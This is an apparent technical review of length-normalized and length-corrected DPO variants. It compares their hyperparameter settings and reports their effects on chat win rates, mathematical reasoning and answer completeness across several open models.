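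### Why open recipes use length-normalized DPO

The Allen Institute for AI chose length-normalized DPO for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, two model families whose training methods it has published in detail. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), dividing by length should help with the length bias in human and model preferences. But the institute based its decision on a trial with UltraFeedback and an early SFT model, scored by the average over a set of benchmarks. The table leaves out two runs with reinforcement learning, which scored 54.5 and 55.5.

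| Loss | β | Learning rate | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
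| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT model, in two of its six settings. Its scores varied by 10.5 points across the six settings, five times its best run's lead over plain DPO. Plain DPO had only one run, with three passes over the data. With the same learning rate and number of passes as that run, length-normalized DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, so its best score may be due as much to stopping after one pass as to the loss. The trial was a sensible way to choose a training recipe, but it is weak evidence that normalization is better.

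Later projects have nevertheless built on this choice. *Olmo 3* (2025) cites Tulu 3 for the loss and keeps $\beta$ at 5 for its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. It tunes the learning rate and the number of pairs instead, because performance peaked at a point that differed by task and then fell. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, follows Tulu 3's recommendation and uses the same loss for six open models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the loss with $\beta = 5$ as the standard setting for an Olmo model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* supports Tulu 3's decision against SimPO. On Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, SimPO averaged about a point lower than DPO, even after a search over four pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and two dataset sizes.

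Length normalization has a practical advantage for models that reason at length, such as some Olmo 3 models. Suppose two answers have 10,000 tokens each, and the chosen one's log ratio is higher by 0.01 per token. Plain DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a logit of 10, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. Length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$ gives a logit of 0.05, so the model keeps learning from the pair.

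The data can also be a reason to use length normalization. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used it because 447 of its 647 pairs concerned style, and a model could otherwise have lowered the loss on those pairs by changing only the length of its answers.

### Settings that do not transfer

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier work may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported baselines that were too weak. The settings that different groups use or recommend vary widely. The table's entry for *Dr. SoW* (2024), a study of cheaper preference labels, is the range that study searched, and the entry for R-DPO is the range Meng and colleagues searched.

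| Source | SimPO β | SimPO γ | LN-DPO β | R-DPO α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, original settings | 2–2.5 | 0.3–1.6 | – | 0.05–1.0 |
| Meng and colleagues, with ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3 | – | – |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 1–1.5 | about 1.2 | 1–2 | – |
| *Dr. SoW* | 10–18 | 0.3 × β | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.3 or 1.4 | – | 0.01 |
| *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* | – | – | 5 | – |
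| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | – | – | 0.5 | – |

Some of the variation in SimPO's settings is less drastic than it looks, because the target gap in average log probability is the ratio $\gamma/\beta$. A $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 3, for example, give a moderate gap of 0.3. In Meng and colleagues' original settings, the ratio ranged from 0.12 for Mistral-Instruct to 0.8 for Mistral-Base. *Dr. SoW* found that the ratio had little effect and fixed it at 0.3, but still searched for new settings on every dataset because SimPO's training was unstable. Lu and colleagues found that SimPO collapsed when they trained it with DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 for three passes over the data.

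The learning rate can matter more than the choice of loss. When Meng and colleagues raised it from $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, SimPO's LC win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 38.8% to 53.7%, though the model got worse at mathematics.

Tulu 3's trial of LN-DPO against DPO also varied how strongly training kept the model close to the reference model, because $\beta$ applies per token in LN-DPO and per answer in DPO. For 300-token answers, the trial's LN-DPO setting of 5 is equivalent to 0.017 in DPO, one-sixth of the 0.1 it used for DPO, so the constraint was weaker in LN-DPO. The best $\beta$ also depends on answer length. Ahrabian and colleagues think they needed a lower $\beta$ for SimPO than Meng and colleagues did because the answers in the two training sets differ in average length.

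R-DPO's $\alpha$ is even harder to carry over, because the loss multiplies it by the difference between the two answers' token counts. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a 20-token difference adds 0.2 to the logit when the longer answer is the preferred one. At the first training step, such a pair has a weight of 0.45, close to the 0.5 it would have under DPO. A 200-token difference adds 2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The same $\alpha$ is therefore mild on a dataset of short summaries and severe on one of long chat answers. Its effect also depends on $\beta$ and on how many tokens the tokenizer splits a text into.

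Meng and colleagues' range for $\alpha$ is surprisingly high by this calculation. Even at the lower end of 0.05, a preferred answer that is 200 tokens longer adds 10 to the logit, so the model would at first learn almost nothing from that pair. Yet their R-DPO models wrote answers only 1 to 10% shorter than DPO's. Either training stopped far short of the optimum or their code scales the penalty differently from the formula. In either case, using the same $\alpha$ in another implementation could give very different results.

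### The starting model

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained three models on UltraFeedback with several losses and tuned each on an older version of AlpacaEval. The table gives length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / 14.5 | 18.8 / 25.1 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
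| DPO | 23.7 / 18.1 | 21.7 / 24.2 | 9.0 / 8.1 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / 20.1 | 25.0 / 27.6 | 9.9 / 11.8 |
| SimPO | 26.3 / 19.7 | 26.7 / 28.7 | 5.2 / 3.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 / 20.4 | 25.5 / 27.1 | 8.7 / 10.0 |

SimPO beat DPO on the Mistral and Llama models but barely improved the OLMo model, whereas DPO roughly doubled OLMo's length-controlled win rate. SimPO worked best on OLMo with the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ tested, which suggests that larger updates hurt the model more than they helped it.

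N-DPO and N-SimPO address another weakness of these losses. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, training can make both answers less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that the data do not contain. Im and colleagues add a penalty for any change in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x)=\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

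The exponent $1/|y|$ turns an answer's probability into a per-token average, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. N-DPO combines this penalty with length-normalized DPO. It beat plain DPO on both measures for all three models, by 0.9 to 3.3 points on LC win rate. The penalty accounts for at least part of this gain, because scores were lower when the group set $\lambda$ to zero, leaving only the normalization. Adding the penalty to SimPO greatly improved results on the OLMo model but slightly lowered the LC win rate on the other two.

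Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the drop in probability. After DPO training on the Llama model, most tokens had log ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log ratio in an answer was typically about −10. Dividing by length does not remove the influence of such outliers. In the earlier example, with answers of 300 and 100 tokens, the average log ratios differed by only 0.01. Lowering one token's log ratio by 10 in the longer answer would reduce that answer's average by 0.033, more than three times the difference LN-DPO is supposed to measure.

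## What happens to mathematics and reasoning?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so accuracy does not depend on whether a judge favors long answers. These problems also need written working, which a length correction might cut. The usual test in research on length-corrected DPO is GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. After preference training, some models lose more than a third of their score on it and others lose nothing. Plain DPO often causes much of the loss, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the learning rate and on how researchers run the test.

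### Losses after training on chat answers

Meng and colleagues ran GSM8K on the same models they used to compare SimPO with DPO on chat prompts. They put five solved examples in each prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
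| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 55.7 |

Plain DPO lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average. R-DPO scored another 2.8 points lower and SimPO another 1.9, so most of the drop came from preference training rather than the length correction.

The extra drop in accuracy from length correction is also less certain. With 1,300 questions, chance in the choice of questions could plausibly explain a gap of less than about four points between two models that score around 50%. Only three of the ten gaps between a corrected method and DPO reach that size: R-DPO's on Llama-3-Instruct and SimPO's on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that repeated training runs also vary by a couple of points. Meng and colleagues chose a separate learning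 rate for each method, so even the three large gaps may not be due to the length correction.

Other abilities held up much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, none of the three methods lost more than 1.6 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, usually rose, in one case by 14 points. These gains can hide the loss in mathematics in an average score. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO raised the average of six benchmarks from 62.3 to 63.4 even though GSM8K accuracy fell by almost 15 points.

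### Smaller losses in other tests

Two other groups trained models with the same losses and mostly found little change. The first six rows below come from Liu and colleagues, who developed LD-DPO, and the last two from Lu and colleagues, who developed SamPO. All figures are GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
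| Llama 2 13B, Base | 34.2 | 35.6 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 44.0 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 56.3 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, Base | 82.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, Instruct | 88.6 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 40.6 | 43.4 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 41.6 | – |
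| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 75.1 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.1 | 76.6 | – |

Apart from SimPO's collapse on Tülu 2, no method lost more than 2.7 points. LD-DPO and SamPO never lost more than one point, but their gains over DPO are too small to count as an improvement in mathematics. Iterative SamPO, which updates the reference model during training, did slightly better on Llama 3, with scores of 77.6 to 78.0 across three random seeds.

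Differences in how researchers run the test explain some of the disagreement. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 in Meng and colleagues' test, 75.1 in Lu and colleagues' and 82.6 in Liu and colleagues'. That 14-point range is as large as many of the reported losses.

Lu and colleagues tested the SimPO model that Meng and colleagues had released, using eight solved examples per prompt instead of five. It scored 72.9, only 2.1 points below its starting model. In Meng and colleagues' own test, the original Llama-3-Instruct SimPO model had lost 18 points. The two are probably the same model, since the released model's chat scores closely match those published for the original. Meng and colleagues suggest that the losses may come partly from a mismatch in chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A model trained heavily on one template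 may do worse without it even if it can still do the arithmetic.

Some of the damage was real, however. Users of the released Llama-3 SimPO models complained of worse results on GSM8K and MMLU. Meng and colleagues also found a large drop when they used a different test that includes no solved examples.

### The learning rate

That investigation used the version of SimPO with better labels and varied only the learning rate. The table shows the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on the two tests given without examples, all in percent.

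| Learning rate | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The middle rate kept two-thirds of the gain in LC win rate and lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.5 points, compared with 21.1 points at the highest rate. Meng and colleagues describe this larger drop as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. All three runs used the same length normalization, so normalization alone cannot have caused the drop.

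The lower rate also removes SimPO's lead on chat prompts. At $5 \times 10^{-7}$ its LC win rate was 44.6%, below the 48.2% that DPO reached at its own best settings. But that DPO model had also lost mathematical ability. It scored 54.5 in the five-example test, close to the 55.7 that SimPO scored at the highest rate, where SimPO's LC win rate was 5.5 points above DPO's. Plotting chat results against mathematics scores for both methods over the full range of learning rates would give a better comparison.

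The learning rate also helps explain why the other groups found smaller losses. Liu and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every model. Lu and colleagues used $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama 3, where SimPO lost nothing, and $10^{-6}$ for Tülu 2, where it lost 11 points.

But a high learning rate damages some methods more than others. At the same rate on Tülu 2, plain DPO gained almost three points, even though it trained for three passes over the data and SimPO for one. SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, which may make it more sensitive to the rate. Losses also occur at low rates. Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs lost 6 points on Mistral-Base at $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and 15 on Llama-3-Base at $6 \times 10^{-7}$, though Liu and colleagues' similar run on Llama-3-Base, at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, lost only 2.

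The starting model also matters. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 87.4 on GSM8K before preference training, between 87.4 and 88.3 after SimPO at three learning rates up to $10^{-6}$, and 88.5 after plain DPO. SimPO still clearly changed the model, raising its LC win rate by about 20 points in every run. Meng and colleagues do not know why Gemma kept its mathematical ability and Llama did not.

### Whether shorter working is to blame

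If a length correction hurts mathematics by making models skip steps, accuracy should fall most where answers become shortest. GSM8K accuracy does not follow that pattern when length is measured on chat answers. The table compares R-DPO and SimPO with plain DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments, using answer length on AlpacaEval 2 and the difference in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points.

| Setting | R-DPO: length | R-DPO: GSM8K | SimPO: length | SimPO: GSM8K |
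|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | −10% | −3.6 | +26% | +0.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | −1% | −3.3 | +21% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | −4% | +0.6 | +13% | −7.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −2% | −5.9 | −3% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | −3% | −1.5 | −11% | +1.1 |

SimPO did much worse than DPO in two settings, and its chat answers were longer than DPO's in both. Where its answers were shorter, it did slightly better. R-DPO's largest loss came with answers only 2% shorter. This evidence is indirect, because a model can write long chat answers and still skip steps in mathematics. Meng and colleagues do not report the length of the working on GSM8K, so we cannot tell from their results whether it got shorter.

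Experiments by Lu and colleagues also suggest that the length of chat answers and mathematical accuracy can vary separately. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SamPO at five values of $\beta$. The average length of chat answers ranged from 317 to 424 tokens, but GSM8K accuracy stayed between 76.4 and 77.8. The model with the shortest answers scored 76.4 and the one with the longest scored 77.0.

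Training on a subset of pairs in which the chosen answer was always the shorter one lowered Tülu 2's GSM8K accuracy from 40.6% to 34.5% with plain DPO but raised it to 41.7% with SamPO. Learning from shorter answers therefore does not necessarily reduce mathematical accuracy.

Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, that long reasoning can cause mistakes, especially in small models. Extra steps give a model more chances to make a wrong inference or lose track of the question. Their main evidence comes from ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles that require from one to more than five steps of deduction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

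| Starting model | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Base | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 47.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 52.8 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 55.2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, Base | 54.5 | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, Instruct | 58.1 | 59.1 | 59.7 |

LD-DPO beat DPO on all six models, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. On the three Base models, it mostly avoided a loss that DPO caused. Only Llama 3 Instruct improved by more than two points over its starting score.

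In one puzzle, Anne is cold, cold people are furry, and the question is whether Anne is furry. The DPO model correctly concluded at the start that she is, then worked through several irrelevant facts and, after 231 tokens, said that the answer could not be determined. The LD-DPO model answered correctly in 43 tokens. The example shows how extra text can spoil a correct deduction, but Liu and colleagues chose it as an illustration. They do not report average lengths on ProofWriter or check whether longer working leads to more errors.

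LD-DPO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench's reasoning questions, with 5.90 against 5.55 out of 10 for Llama 3 Instruct and 7.25 against 6.45 for Qwen2 Instruct. MT-Bench has only ten reasoning questions, each with a follow-up, so these differences are weak evidence. Lu and colleagues' human ratings, in which SamPO beat DPO by ten points on logical and mathematical questions, are stronger evidence that a length correction can improve reasoning.

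### Adding a supervised loss

Training can also protect mathematical ability by rewarding the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. Meng and colleagues tried this by adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to SimPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\bigr]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term, which falls only when the chosen answer becomes more probable. On Llama-3-Instruct with better labels, the term raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7 to 64.1, recovering 8.4 of the 13.0 points that SimPO had lost. But it lowered the LC win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% and the raw win rate from 47.5% to 36.5%.

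A lower learning rate may be a better remedy than the extra term. At $5 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO without the term had an LC win rate of 44.6% and a GSM8K score 1.5 points below the starting model's, while the version with the term was still 4.6 points below. The two GSM8K results come from different tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

Meng and colleagues compared other preference losses from 2023 and 2024, and their results help separate the effect of the SFT term from that of length normalization. In the next table, the last column is the LC win rate for Llama-3-Instruct, and all scores are percentages.

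| Loss | Divides by length | SFT term | GSM8K, Llama-3-Base | GSM8K, Llama-3-Instruct | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.3 | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | yes | no | 31.5 | 50.7 | 44.7 |
| DPO | no | no | 38.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| IPO | no | no | 22.7 | 58.2 | 35.6 |
| KTO | no | no | 39.0 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | yes | yes | 50.0 | 64.6 | 28.5 |
| RRHF | yes | yes | 44.3 | 66.1 | 31.3 |
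| SLiC-HF | no | yes | 48.8 | 66.6 | 26.9 |
| CPO | no | yes | 46.9 | 67.4 | 28.9 |

All four losses with an SFT term stayed within about four points of the starting score, whether or not they divide by length, while the four without one lost at least seven points. ORPO compares length-normalized probabilities, much as SimPO does, yet it preserved most of one model's accuracy and improved the other's. Dividing by length evidently does not have to reduce mathematical ability.

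The losses that include an SFT term may have preserved mathematics scores simply because they changed the model less, since they also improved chat scores much less. There are also exceptions on the Mistral models. With RRHF, the score fell from 28.1 to 4.8 on Mistral-Base, and ORPO scored 36.9 on Mistral-Instruct, below DPO's 40.3.

Im and colleagues saw an even steeper trade-off when they added an SFT term to DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The LC win rate fell to 4.1%, below the starting model's 18.8%. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the LC win rate fell much less, from 23.2% to 20.6%, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 75.6. The results probably depend heavily on the training data and the strength of the SFT term.

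### How correct answers can become less likely

The SFT term counteracts the tendency of DPO and SimPO to make both answers in a pair less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start with a log probability of −100, and training lowers these to −105 and −125. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO logit rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than before.

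Im and colleagues use an example with three possible answers to show where the lost probability goes. The model starts by giving A a probability of 0.4 and B and C 0.3 each. It is then trained on a single pair in which B is better than A. If both A and B become less likely, C becomes more likely, even though nobody labelled C as good.

This may do more harm in mathematics than in conversation, because an arithmetic step usually has only one correct result, while a chat question usually has many acceptable answers. Meng and colleagues cite work by Pal and others, who noticed the problem in pairs of solutions that differ by a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5".

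The explanation is consistent with the finding that adding an SFT term helps, but it remains a hypothesis for the drops in GSM8K scores. Meng and colleagues trained on general chat data and did not measure whether correct GSM8K solutions became less likely. They also list the training data, training settings and chat templates as possible causes.

### Keeping the total probability steady

N-DPO and N-SimPO address the same problem by penalizing changes in the pair's combined probability. Unlike an SFT term, this penalty does not always raise the probability of the chosen answer. When the combined probability has fallen, the penalty acts most strongly on the least likely tokens, because a small change in a tiny probability changes its logarithm a lot.

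Im and colleagues tested their models on MMLU and six tests of science and common sense, but not on mathematics. The table shows the average change from the starting model, in percentage points. DPOP, the remedy that Pal and others proposed, is a version of DPO that penalizes the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

| Starting model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO | DPO + SFT term | DPOP |
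|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −2.8 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 | −4.9 | +1.3 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on all three models and had higher LC win rates. DPOP was the only method to raise the average every time, but its LC win rates were no better than the starting models', so it preserved knowledge without the chat improvement. N-SimPO improved on SimPO only with Llama. On OLMo, it lost 14 points on an easy science test, although it nearly tripled SimPO's raw win rate on chat prompts.

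On Llama, Im and colleagues used a higher learning rate for N-DPO than for DPO ($10^{-6}$ versus $3 \times 10^{-7}$), yet N-DPO's average rose and DPO's fell. A suitable penalty may allow a higher learning rate without forgetting. But N-DPO also adds length normalization and uses a different $\beta$, and the group published only chat results for the version without the penalty, so it is unclear which change protected the other abilities.

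Some of the gains on Llama may reflect the test format more than knowledge. The starting model scored only 43.3 on MMLU in this study, while Meng and colleagues measured 67.1 for the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. N-SimPO raised the score by 8.5 points after training on chat answers, which seem unlikely to teach that much academic knowledge. Im and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so we can't tell from their results whether the models kept their abilities while writing less.

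### Preference pairs made for mathematics

Most of these experiments trained models on chat data and then tested them on mathematics. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, instead trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. An incorrect solution often begins with correct steps, so training a model to reject the whole solution can make those steps less likely too.

Length normalization can make this worse. Suppose a correct solution has 150 tokens, a wrong one has 100, and both begin with the same 40 tokens of correct working. Plain DPO pushes the probability of each shared token up and down equally, so the effects cancel. LN-DPO and SimPO scale the upward push by 1/150 and the downward push by 1/100, so training makes the correct opening less likely. SamPO does the same on average, because it samples only two-thirds of the longer solution. LD-DPO avoids the problem by counting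 both openings in full. If the correct solution is the shorter one, LN-DPO, SimPO and SamPO make the shared opening more likely instead.

Lin's method, MDPO, uses SimPO's loss but moves the shared steps into the prompt for some of its pairs, so the loss no longer applies to them. It combines three kinds of pairs:

- Complete solutions, one with the correct final answer and one without.
- Continuations from the point where the reasoning went wrong. To find that point, Lin has a model complete the solution several times after each step and looks for a step that makes wrong final answers more common.
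- Corrections of arithmetic errors, which GPT-4 finds and repairs.

Lin made 30,000 such pairs from the training sets of GSM8K and the harder MATH, and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on them for eight passes at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The table gives accuracy in percent. Step-DPO, an earlier method, applies DPO to single steps.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 54.2 |
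| DPO | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| SimPO | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Step-DPO | 82.1 | 55.1 |
| MDPO | 83.4 | 56.5 |

MDPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy slightly, from 79.4 to 80.3 on GSM8K and from 30.0 to 31.2 on MATH. Qwen2's gain of 2.3 points on MATH is probably more than chance, since the test has 5,000 problems, but its gain of 1.7 points on GSM8K could be chance. GPT-4's corrections may have helped as much as the change in the loss.

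The SimPO row is more directly relevant to length correction. With mathematical pairs and a moderate learning rate, SimPO did as well as plain DPO and lost no accuracy. The accuracy figures come without answer lengths, so it is unclear whether the solutions became shorter.

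## Do shorter answers leave out what the reader needs?

A complete answer contains the facts, steps and caveats that the reader needs. Win rates measure completeness only indirectly, because a judge can prefer an answer that leaves out an important warning. Mathematics tests don't measure it, since they check only the final result. Testing whether a length correction makes answers less complete requires a separate measure, which researchers have rarely applied to length-corrected DPO.

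### Counting facts and checking required points

The simplest way to check whether an answer is complete is to ask a model to rate it. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences about long answers, a model rates each answer's completeness from 1 to 5. The prompt defines a complete answer as one that addresses every part of the question and omits nothing crucial. Such overall judgments can miss serious gaps. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested models on 60 clinical scenarios. A structured evaluation found harm from missing information in 551 responses, and a general judge found none in 477 of them.

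Counting facts relies less on a judge's overall impression. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer into small factual claims and compute the share that a reliable source supports. That share is the answer's precision. It says nothing about omissions, since an answer consisting of one true sentence scores 100%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore combines precision with a measure of recall. If an answer contains $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported facts, then

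$$\text{Precision} = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad \text{Recall@}K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of facts that earns full marks. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. With $K = 20$, a brief answer with 8 supported facts and no errors has a precision of 100%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 57%. A longer answer with 20 supported facts and 5 errors has an F1 of 89%. But all facts count equally, so 20 true and trivial facts earn full recall even if the answer omits the one that matters.

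Scoring an answer against a list of required points can show whether it leaves out what the reader needs. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) made such lists for 1,813 everyday questions, such as what a dish contains and how to cook it. Human annotators verified each list and sorted the points by importance. Critical points carry 60% of the score, valuable ones 30% and background 10%. An answer earns nothing for a point it misses and loses marks for a point it contradicts. An answer that covers every critical point and nothing else therefore scores 60%. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 58.7%, so even strong models give answers that are far from complete. But the lists take a lot of work, and according to *LongRecall* (2025), which proposes another measure of recall, judging completeness on fully open-ended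 questions remains unsolved.

### What researchers have tested

No published test of R-DPO, LN-DPO, SimPO, SamPO or LD-DPO appears to count supported facts or check answers against a list of required points. Lu and colleagues' human ratings of SamPO come closest, but raters can accept an incomplete answer. Meng and colleagues analyze the length of SimPO's answers but not what the answers omit.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) illustrates what such a test could report by measuring factual precision and level of detail separately. Supervised fine-tuning raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 10.9 points on average but reduced detail by more than 25%, a loss that a precision score alone would have hidden. With DPO added, precision was 22.8 points above the original model's, and detail matched or exceeded the original's on four of six datasets.

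Tests of other ways to shorten answers show that omissions are hard to detect. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) presents a method that needs no further training. An automatic judge found requested information missing from 22.9% of the shortened answers and 12.6% of the ordinary ones. However, the judge agreed poorly with manual checks, which found none of 24 sampled answers incomplete. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) reports the opposite error. When a method withheld sentences from answers, two automatic judges missed the harm, which only careful reading revealed. The paper also warns that a method for reducing wordiness can pass the usual quality checks while teaching a model only where to stop. It recommends comparing every such method with simply cutting answers off at the same length.

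### Can length normalization teach a model to stop early?

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue that length normalization encourages models to end poor answers early. Longer answers in their tests had a higher average log probability per token, which is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding about early tokens. SimPO's loss falls when the rejected answer's average falls, so ending that answer early would also reduce the loss.

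Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token. The rejected answer has 200 tokens, of which the first 50 average −1.3 and the other 150 average −0.7, for an overall average of −0.85. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the logit is $2 \times (-0.8 + 0.85) - 1 = -0.9$ and the loss is 1.24. If the rejected answer stopped after 50 tokens, its average would be −1.3, the logit would be 0 and the loss would be 0.69. Shortening the rejected answer would therefore cut the loss by almost half without teaching the model anything about why that answer was worse.

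The answers in a preference pair are fixed, and each update changes only the probabilities of their tokens. This leaves a gap in the argument, which assumes that training can change the length of the rejected answer. If the end-of-answer token counts as part of the answer, lowering the rejected answer's probability also makes the model less likely to stop where that answer stopped, which should lengthen answers.

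The evidence is mixed. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in most of Meng and colleagues' settings, but Lu and colleagues' SimPO model averaged under 15 tokens on dialogues, so severe shortening does happen, whatever its cause. Gupta and colleagues found SimPO's answers relatively terse, but terseness alone doesn't show that the answers left out anything the reader needed.

Their remedy is a penalty on ending an answer early:

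$$\lambda \sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\cdot\,\max(0,\; L_{\max} - |y|)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt in the training data. If a prompt has answers of 300 and 100 tokens, the penalty for stopping at token 100 is $200\lambda$ times the probability of stopping there, and the longer answer has no penalty. The penalty applies to both good and poor answers, so it also discourages a model from ending a short answer that is already complete.

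The table compares SimPO with REFA's main version on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the LC and raw win rates in percent.

| Setting | SimPO | REFA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 / 20.8 | 22.8 / 20.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 / 20.3 | 25.6 / 23.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 / 34.8 | 32.5 / 34.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 / 40.5 | 49.7 / 50.7 |

REFA did clearly better than SimPO on both Llama models and about equally well on Mistral. But the penalty may not be the reason. Gupta and colleagues took the SimPO results from Meng and colleagues' paper, while REFA learns from more than two answers per prompt and, in the Instruct settings, from data scored by a newer reward model. A more direct test varied the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, on Mistral-Base. A stronger penalty made answers longer, and a moderate one gave the best balance of win rates and length. Controlling when answers stop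 therefore seems to raise win rates.

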